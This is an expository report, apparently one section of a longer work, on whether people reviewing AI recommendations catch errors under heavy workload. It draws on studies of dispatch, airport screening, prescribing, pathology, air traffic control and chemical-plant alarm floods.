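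The center often doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. In the surge example, 72 errors got through. If only 12 of them come back as complaints or rework, the center will count 48 catches among 60 known errors and report a catch rate of 80%, the same as the true rate on quiet shifts.

Experts can correct this by judging a random sample of accepted recommendations, preferably without seeing what the AI or the dispatcher decided. An audit of 200 of the 900 recommendations accepted in the surge would find about 16 errors, which implies about 72 among all 900. With a sample that size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 100. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes keeping similar records for AI-produced research, including how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review or later.

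Reviewers also change as they get used to a tool, so comparing a calm first week with a stormy tenth week can't separate the effect of habit from the effect of load. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials dealt with repeated exposure. They call the effect on someone seeing the advice for the first time the immediate effect, and the further change with use the habituation effect. Together these make up the tool's total effect at the time of measurement. A separate skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it.

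One common trial design switches the advice on and off at random from case to case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results once habits form, because a dispatcher working without advice at three o'clock may have relied on it all morning. In their alternative, the "stepped double wedge", some dispatchers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. With five time periods this makes ten groups, so it needs at least ten dispatchers, and its estimates are less precise. It also assumes that one dispatcher's access to the tool doesn't affect another's decisions. A shared queue breaks that assumption, since dispatchers who clear cases faster with AI shorten the queue for their colleagues too.

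### How many errors a comparison needs

To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, a center needs about 81 AI errors in each load band. That allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, 81 errors take some 1,600 cases per band, and someone has to establish the right answer for them. A two-hour storm with 150 cases an hour supplies about 15 errors, so the center would have to combine five or six storms. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, takes about 293 errors and nearly 6,000 cases per band.

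The formula treats errors as independent, but in a blackout a hundred identical approvals may come from one judgment. Errors that reach the same dispatcher are also related, because some people catch more than others. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between people, the errors from six dispatchers carry no more information than 60 independent ones, however long the study runs. A center that compared one team of six on quiet shifts with a different six in storms could therefore never reach the equivalent of 81 independent errors. Comparing the same people under both loads avoids most of the problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, reports that a result about planted defects no longer held after a correction for clustering. The original test had treated 24 observations as independent.

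### Planting errors on purpose

To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, a center can place known wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, among real ones, under safeguards. Because the center already knows the right answer, it doesn't have to wait for complaints. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it and gives immediate feedback. If the screener spots the fake item, they examine the bag again without it.

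In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners over four years. The software added fake items to 2.9% of bags. Roughly 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, require a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. At the same seeding rate, a dispatcher who handles 15 cases an hour would need about 230 hours to encounter 100 seeded errors.

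Screeners who scored well on fake items also did better in 1,184 covert tests with real prohibited items. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% probably stops fewer than 90% of real threats. Scores also rose over the years, either because screeners improved or because they came to recognize the images. As the scores bunched near the top, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

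Seeding can also inflate the catch rate by making errors less rare, since people are worse at finding things that rarely occur. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, notes both this effect and evidence that seeded defects can overstate detection. Changes in a seeded catch rate are therefore easier to trust than its level.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) related such scores to load, using 642,035 test images and 1,482 screeners. Detection fell slightly as load and time at the screen increased, but the differences between individual screeners were far larger. The analysis controlled for season because bag contents change over the year. However, it averaged load over the whole day, so a twenty-minute rush would barely show.

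The airport's system also didn't record false alarms, so Latscha and colleagues could not separate sensitivity from criterion. A dispatch center that tests dispatchers only with planted errors would have the same problem, because they could score perfectly by rejecting every recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends also testing people with surprising but true statements. In dispatch, that could be a recommendation to send a more distant ambulance because the nearer one would have to cross a flooded road.

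ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. An emergency center should not put a false priority on a real caller's case, because a stroke patient, unlike a bag at an airport, can't wait while someone looks again. Adding invented cases at the airport's rate would take about ten minutes of dispatcher time every hour while real callers waited, at 150 cases an hour and 2.4 minutes each. The center could run old cases on a training desk instead. An appliance repair service could seed wrong part numbers and have the software correct them before anyone ships a part. In both settings, staff should know that such tests take place, as the airport screeners did.

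### Simulations and accidents

In a surge simulation, researchers can give the same dispatchers comparable sets of cases, with errors of matched difficulty, at two speeds and in random order. The researchers know every right answer, and no caller is at risk. But dispatchers also know that no caller is at risk, and may check less carefully for that reason, or more carefully than on an ordinary shift because they are in an exercise. A two-hour exercise also can't reproduce conditions ten hours into a storm. If researchers include enough errors to reach the sample size they need, errors become unrealistically common.

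A software fault can sometimes be used to test human review. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch fed some wrong inputs into the calculation, so staff saw wrong scores in real cases, and the researchers could later calculate the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. However, many of the errors were small, and staff could also use what the caller told them and the county's records.

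The hotline study did not examine workload, and the appeals-court study covered a surge but offered no way to identify which rulings were wrong. A software glitch that lasted through both quiet weeks and a storm could show whether dispatchers miss more of the software's errors when queues are long, if the center had saved what each dispatcher saw, what the software should have shown and how many cases were waiting.

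## Do busy or hurried people accept more wrong advice?

In 1993, the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people supervising an automated system missed many of its failures when they also had manual tasks. Their volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed its failures when supervising it was their only task. A dispatcher who talks to crews by radio while an AI sorts incoming calls has a similar mix of manual and supervisory work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper on measuring how prone people are to complacency, likewise describes complacency as less likely when people have only one task.

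During a storm, a dispatcher has to monitor the radio during calls, answer a supervisor who interrupts with a question, and make a decision before the target time runs out, all while a screen shows forty callers waiting. Researchers have mostly tested these pressures separately, with different results.

### Four explanations

Divided attention is the simplest explanation. A dispatcher who is listening to a crew can't properly read a transcript, so dispatchers should miss errors whenever tasks overlap, even without a deadline.

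Busy people may also gather less information. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, this is a sensible choice because every second spent on one transcript makes other callers wait. If this is the main cause, we would expect dispatchers to open fewer transcripts during a surge, but still to notice the line about the limp arm when they do open one.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that hurried people stop adjusting sooner and so end up closer to the AI's suggestion. If so, a hurried dispatcher who thinks "possible stroke" before the AI's suggestion appears should tend to stay with that thought because it came first.

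*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), a study in which people classified ships with an automated aid, raises the possibility that operators with a high workload rely on their earlier impression of the aid and stop updating it. The study did not test this idea, because its participants had only one task. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of calls on quiet nights and 12% in a storm. A dispatcher who has stopped learning would keep trusting it during the storm as if it were wrong in only 5%.

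### Longer cases and interruptions

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that would be dangerous for them. In some cases the system gave correct alerts, and in others it gave none. In the rest, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check any medicine in the system's built-in drug reference.

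The researchers also varied the workload. Short cases listed three medicines, while long ones listed eight and gave more facts about the patient. In some of the short cases, the system interrupted the student once with a dose calculation.

| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Withheld a safe medicine, no alerts | Withheld it, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
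| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts greatly increased both kinds of error, while correct alerts cut the share of dangerous medicines that students missed to about 8%. Interruptions and longer cases made no significant difference to either kind of error. With wrong alerts, students did slightly better in the long cases than in the short ones, though the gap could easily be due to chance.

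The interruption was mild. It happened once per case, while the student was viewing drug information, so it affected only students who had already started to check. A ringing phone can also keep a dispatcher from opening the transcript at all.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used logs from the same experiment to see how the students had checked. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts, and those who didn't look it up missed the danger more often. With wrong alerts, 46% of students missed the danger despite opening the page that described it, compared with 35% without alerts. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It counts against the idea that people only gather less information, because some students had the information on the screen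 and did not take it in.

When students opened the reference work, they spent 33.6% of their time reading it in short cases and 19.5% in long ones. Given the typical length of each kind of case, that is roughly 18 seconds of reading per listed medicine in short cases and 8 seconds in long ones. A dispatcher with a growing queue would have to cut checking in much the same way, yet the students made no more errors in long cases than in short ones. One likely reason is that they opened the page on the dangerous medicine about as often in both. Another is that three-quarters or more of them were already missing it when the alerts were wrong, so a heavier load could not add many more errors. The experiment also imposed no time limit.

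### Does load cause the errors?

In a separate analysis of the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it. If overload had caused the misses, the students who missed it should have had the higher load.

The most likely explanation is that checking takes effort. A student who looks up eight medicines and compares them with the patient's test results will find the case more tiring than one who relies on the alerts. The lower load would then be a result of checking less rather than its cause. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera connect this with the view of people as "cognitive misers", who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking. However, the pattern held only for missed dangers. Students who acted on false alarms experienced about the same load as those who didn't.

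Load from outside may still be harmful despite this finding, because measured load combines the demands of the task with the effort a person chooses to make, and a storm increases the demands. Comparing long and short cases tests cause better, because each student did both and the researchers decided which cases were long. Students found the long cases more demanding but made no more errors. The lower load among students who missed errors is mainly a reason for dispatch centers to be careful with staff surveys, since a dispatcher who accepted every suggestion may report an easy shift.

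The students had no second task, yet the wrong alerts misled most of them. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies published between 1983 and 2015 and concluded that automation bias also occurs in people doing a single task. In the single-task studies, the task was usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's answer was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the difficulty of the decision matters more than the number of tasks. Few of the 40 studies had tested whether the bias was statistically significant compared with people working without the aid, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies implies.

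Judging whether a stroke might have caused a fall is closer to diagnosis than to watching gauges, so we should expect dispatchers to accept some wrong advice even on quiet nights. A surge would make this problem worse.

### Working against a deadline

Most experiments with deadlines have found that hurried people rely more on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) gave planners of simulated missile strikes less time toward the end of a mission. The planners used the software more often, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly.

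Time pressure can also make people more willing to follow good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people followed it and did as well or better. The 2013 experiment found this benefit only when the target was hard to find. This suggests that hurry may make dispatchers less likely to reject good advice (disuse) but more likely to accept bad advice. The change might be largest for calls that a dispatcher can't settle quickly alone.

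In Rieger and Manzey's (2022) *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, participants searched X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of the two experiments, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Anchoring doesn't explain these results well, because hurried people who anchored on a highly reliable aid should have performed nearly as well as the aid.

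Swaroop and colleagues directly measured how often people accepted flawed advice. Their participants solved logic puzzles, using a list of rules and symptoms to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The study measured overreliance as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was second-best or wrong.

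In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without on-screen timers. When the AI's advice appeared together with the puzzle, overreliance was 56% with the timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so in many of the blocks without timers, people were still working as if hurried. If dispatchers behave the same way, they might keep skimming transcripts after the queue has cleared.

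The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either a timer throughout a 20-minute session or no timer. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 41% without a timer and 59% with one. Over 100 puzzles with about 40 flawed recommendations, a person with a timer would accept roughly seven more of the flawed ones. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, overreliance rose less, from 36% to 44%, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal.

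This difference fits anchoring, and so does an experiment by Cao and colleagues that Swaroop and colleagues describe. In that experiment, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. Hurried people seem to stick with whichever answer they have first, which is the AI's only if they see its advice before answering. But anchoring may not explain all of the increase in the puzzle experiment. Hurried people did worse on the puzzles even without AI, so some people who agreed with the AI's second-best recommendation might have chosen it anyway.

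In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers used screen and keystroke recordings to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and what share of those steps the AI had saved. The average share was 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit. The hurried developers reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less.

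That experiment measured how much work people handed to the AI, not whether they accepted its mistakes. It also tested the new measure by assuming that time pressure increases reliance, so if reliance had fallen, the researchers might have doubted the measure instead of the assumption. The clearest warning for dispatch is that developers who handed over more work generally understood their finished program less well, although some who used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks understood it well.

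### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they saw the same images with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, and participants could do little more once it ran out.

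The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with enough tumor cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. Suppose the true figure is 35% and a pathologist first estimates 30%. If the AI then gives an estimate of 15% and the pathologist changes theirs to 20%, the wrong advice has turned a correct estimate into an incorrect one.

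This happened in 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%. It happened equally often with the countdown (19 of 280) and without it (19 of 280). In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong judgment. So when experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, their judgments got worse more often than better, even though the AI reduced their average error overall.

The equal counts don't rule out an effect of time pressure. With 280 judgments in each group, the true rate could be about four percentage points higher under time pressure and still have produced counts of 19 and 19. The 7% also understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because its base is all AI-assisted judgments, including those where the AI was right. However, some of the 38 may be due to chance. Every expert worked without AI first and with it second, and someone who estimates 26% one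 day might say 24% two weeks later without any advice.

Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more. On a 0-to-1 scale similar to the weight of advice, their average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. The overturned judgments also ended up further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. However, each group had only 19 of these judgments, and they varied widely. The 8.4-point gap has a standard error of roughly 6, so more data is needed to tell whether the difference is real.

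When a decision depends on a fixed cutoff, a larger error may not matter. If the cutoff is 25% and the true value is above it, estimates of 20% and 10% lead to the same wrong decision. The size of the error can matter in an electric utility's repair forecast, because a dispatcher who is wrong by six hours can leave a crew in the wrong place for much longer than one who is wrong by two.

AI also protected people from some of the effects of hurry in both the pathology experiment and the second puzzle experiment.

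| | No AI, no time pressure | No AI, time pressure | AI, no time pressure | AI, time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' average error (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Puzzle solvers' average score (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The puzzle results with AI are from people who saw its advice and the puzzle at the same time. Under time pressure, they accepted far more flawed advice, but their average score barely fell, partly because half of the flawed recommendations were second-best medicines that still earned half a point. A dispatch center may have no equivalent of this partial credit, because sending an ambulance to a stroke patient at low priority isn't a partly correct decision.

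### Would people with more at stake do better?

Many participants in these experiments were online workers earning a few dollars. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that using such participants inflates the apparent bias. Among the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers, who gain by finishing quickly, to judge things that didn't affect them, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias had tested experts this way.

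This is a reasonable objection to applying percentages from online studies to a 911 center. But the studies also differed in other ways. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may itself make people rely on the AI.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on the same tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, 66% of the tutors' responses and 75.5% of the online participants' responses were also wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the gap probably reflects how they handled the advice more than how well they knew the subject. They also did not differ significantly when the AI gave only its reasoning. Recruiting online seems to have exaggerated overreliance on the AI in some conditions,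 but the tutors relied on it too much as well.

When participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) could win or lose money, they asked for AI advice much less often and were more willing to leave a question unanswered. Even then, advice made them less willing to admit that they didn't know. Dispatchers have far more at stake than a small payment, but they can't skip a call the way participants could skip a question.

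The objection is weaker against the findings on hurry. The puzzle experiment used online workers both with and without the timer, so low motivation alone can't explain why those with the timer relied on the AI more. In the second experiment, the session also lasted 20 minutes however fast people worked, which removed the usual reward for rushing. Motivation could still affect the size of the increase, if people who care about the result still make time to check when they are hurried. The best evidence on that point comes from the pathologists, who were volunteers from the profession. They relied on the AI only slightly more under time pressure.

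### A countdown is different from a queue

Dispatchers with a queue have an incentive to skip checks because the seconds they save go to the next caller, and they can see the people who would benefit. A fixed countdown doesn't create this incentive, since a pathologist who finishes an image in six of the ten allotted seconds gets no extra time for the next one. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in real pathology usually comes from the number of cases, not from a timer on each one.

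The alien puzzles came somewhat closer to a dispatch surge, because participants were supposed to treat as many patients as possible before the session ended. But nobody was waiting for them to finish, and a slow answer didn't harm the next patient. The earlier flight simulations tested overlapping tasks, though mostly with people who were monitoring a machine instead of reviewing its recommendations one by one. The prescribing experiment tested interruptions, but only one per case.

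The visible queue is the least tested of these pressures. The closest match is Snyder, Keppler and Leider's laboratory experiment, in which people serving customers were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when the queue was heavier. But the laboratory queue lasted only one session, and the people waiting in it were not in danger.

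## What have studies in control rooms found?

Control rooms resemble dispatch centers more closely than experiments with logic puzzles or prescriptions do. Operators watch a changing system for hours while juggling several tasks, and a missed error can end in a collision, an explosion or a blackout. In simulator studies, operators have repeatedly followed wrong advice and missed problems that the automation also missed. But few experiments have both introduced automation errors and increased the workload, the combination that matters most in a surge.

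### Air traffic control

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft a safe distance apart within one block of airspace, called a sector. Software can help find conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless someone intervenes. According to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, one person, either a supervisor or a controller, typically makes the final decision. The paper also lists bad weather among the events that reduce the number of flights a sector can take, so a storm can make the work harder even if no extra aircraft arrive.

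Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 undergraduates control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts automatically by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would really conflict. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the other six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10.

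In a logistic model, a student's odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average. A student who normally resolves 80% of these conflicts (odds of four to one) would resolve about 70% when their workload was one point above average and about 57% when it was two points above. The odds also fell by a factor of 1.40 for each point that fatigue rose. Students missed fewer conflicts as their trust rose, although a simple account of complacency would predict more misses.

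The workload result seems to contradict the prescribing experiment, in which the students who missed a dangerous medicine had lower mental load. The difference is probably due to timing, because the air traffic students rated their workload before the conflicting aircraft appeared on the screen. Checking that conflict carefully could not have raised their ratings.

That makes workload a more plausible cause of the misses, but the experiment can't prove it, because Griffiths and colleagues did not give some students heavier traffic than others. A student who had lost track of the aircraft might report a higher workload and also miss the next conflict. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 people and the version of the software that resolved conflicts itself, found no link between workload and performance after a failure. The 2025 experiment found a link with both versions, although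 it was weaker with that one (1.51 times less likely per point, compared with 2.02).

The students with the more automated software resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the others, but took 12.1 seconds longer. All of these failures were silent, so the experiment is evidence about omission errors, and much weaker evidence about whether people accept a wrong recommendation shown on the screen.

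Professional controllers also miss problems that an automated aid fails to report. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulator. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid than without one. But when the aid failed to report a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without an aid, the same pattern Skitka's students had shown with their gauges.

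Other researchers have varied the amount of traffic. *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment* describes a simulator study in Braunschweig, Germany, in which air traffic controllers handled 25, 35, 45 or 55 aircraft an hour. In some sessions, a pilot also asked for priority because a passenger was sick. The heavier traffic and the urgent request make these conditions close to a surge. But the researchers wanted to measure mental workload from heart activity, so they did not vary how often an aid was wrong.

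### The first wrong diagnosis

In process control, operators supervise a plant that mostly runs itself, and step in when something breaks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this work in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a valve sticking open, a warning light came on and the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

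A quarter of the students worked by hand. The rest had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and some versions also recommended or carried out the next steps. The researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly. It made no significant difference whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or did more.

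Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was false. They spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who noticed the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit. A surge might well prevent people from slowing down, but Manzey and colleagues kept the workload the same throughout, so their experiment didn't test this.

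Students with an aid checked its diagnosis less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to confirm the diagnosis, but 91.1% for the hardest faults. Those faults also required them to try a control action and watch the effect, much as a dispatcher might have to call someone back. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip that step.

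A second experiment examined how the habit develops. Eighty-eight engineering students used the most automated aid, and half of them saw it fail at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 9 of 44 |
| Had seen it fail once | 2 of 44 |
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 44 |
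| After 20 correct diagnoses | 5 of 44 |

One early failure seems to have mattered far more than the length of the successful run. Students who had seen the aid fail early kept checking nearly all the necessary readings (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others), even as their stated trust in it slowly recovered. A supervisor who asked them how much they trusted the aid would have missed this lasting change in their behavior.

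The simulation stopped immediately after the final diagnosis, and the researchers asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong advice, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and three of them remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the false diagnosis implied, although the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. The four who misreported the readings showed the same "looking-but-not-seeing" that Lyell and colleagues found with prescriptions, even though they had spent two practice sessions learning the system.

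The samples are small, and the share of people who followed a first wrong diagnosis varied widely: 43% in the first of these experiments, 20% among comparable students in the second, and 21% and 75% in two earlier studies of a similar task. These figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how often a dispatcher would catch a wrong recommendation.

### A chemical plant with AI advice

The aids in those experiments followed a script. A research team based mainly in Dublin and Turin has tested a working AI assistant in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The assistant uses a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge to detect faults, sometimes before any alarm goes off. A second program, trained by trial and error in the simulator, then calculates the exact setting the operator should enter.

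*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of chemical engineering graduate students, 47 in all. One group had an AI assistant and the other had only on-screen procedures. Those with the assistant reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner, kept closer to the prescribed settings and reported a lower workload, but the eventual consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

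The students with the assistant also scored lower on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the plant, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated on the AI's suggestions, while the other group read the procedures. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trade-off and warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance.

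The loss of awareness is less certain than the gain in speed. The researchers measured awareness with questionnaires and by asking participants to think aloud. Among participants who had the assistant, those who acknowledged more of its suggestions scored higher on one of these measures. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that following advice makes people lose track of the plant.

A larger problem for our question is that the experiment did not include wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the assistant's settings as ideal and counted departures from them as human error. An operator who understands little of what is happening can do very well under those conditions. Poor awareness becomes dangerous when the advice is wrong and the operator has to notice.

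*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger experiment on the same simulator, with 92 participants, 87 of whom were included in the analysis. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that prioritized the alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had the AI assistant. In two scenarios with few alarms (a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply), the group with the AI assistant reacted and recovered faster than the third group.

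Abbas and colleagues compared two groups that had the same equipment as the last two of these four groups. The papers probably describe many of the same people, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between separate experiments. The third scenario, though, is one of the few tests of AI advice in conditions resembling a surge.

### Alarm floods

In a control room, the closest equivalent of a long dispatch queue is an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The best-known example happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its investigation as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven, 24 July 1994* (1997).

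A lightning storm that morning disrupted several parts of the refinery at once. In the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. Those pipes could not hold so much liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, some five hours after the storm first disrupted the plant. Twenty-six people were hurt, none seriously.

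In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which was too many for anyone to read, interpret and act on each one. The HSE found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritized, and that the displays gave no overview of the process that might have revealed the mismatch between the vessel's inflow and outflow. It also criticized the plant's management and equipment, so alarm overload was one of several causes.

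The Milford Haven accident is relevant to the review of AI advice because a computer gave the operators a false valve reading. They could have caught the error by comparing the reading with others, but they would have had to do so while hundreds of alarms arrived. Most of the simulator experiments asked people either to catch an error or to handle a flood of alarms, not both. One accident can't show how often operators would fail when they face both, and the valve reading was a faulty indication, not a recommendation that someone had to approve.

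The industry later adopted limits on alarm rates. A British association of engineering equipment users first published EEMUA 191, the guide that many plants use, in 1999. The guide recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. An American standard, ISA-18.2, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. If the two operators at Milford Haven had shared the alarms equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes.

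These limits are based mainly on surveys of working plants, including Bransby and Jenkinson's research for the HSE in the 1990s, and on engineers' judgment of what operators can manage. They do not come from experiments that gradually raised the alarm rate until people began to make mistakes. They are sensible warning signs, but there is no reason to think that performance suddenly collapses at the eleventh alarm.

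Dispatch centers can't apply the alarm limit directly either. When the example desk with six dispatchers receives 150 cases an hour, each dispatcher gets about four in ten minutes, comfortably below the limit for alarms. Yet the desk is overloaded, because each case takes three minutes with a full check. A limit for dispatch would have to account for how long each check takes.

In the third scenario of Amazu and colleagues' study, the cooling system in the formaldehyde simulator failed, with an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the fault, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until the repair was finished.

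Setting priorities among the alarms seems to have helped. Participants with the priority system kept the reactor under control for longer than those with ordinary alarms, and fewer of them let it overheat. The AI assistant's advice had made a large difference when there were few alarms, but adding it when there were many brought almost no measurable gain. The group with AI acknowledged more alarms than the group that had everything except AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept the reactor under control or how many people let it overheat.

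This result is uncertain for three reasons. Each of the two groups had only 21 people, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in the share who let the reactor overheat. The evidence that alarm priorities helped comes from a set of 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance. Besides having different alarms, the scenario involved a different part of the plant from the other two and a fault that the operator could not repair. Either difference could have made the assistant less useful.

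### Trains and power grids

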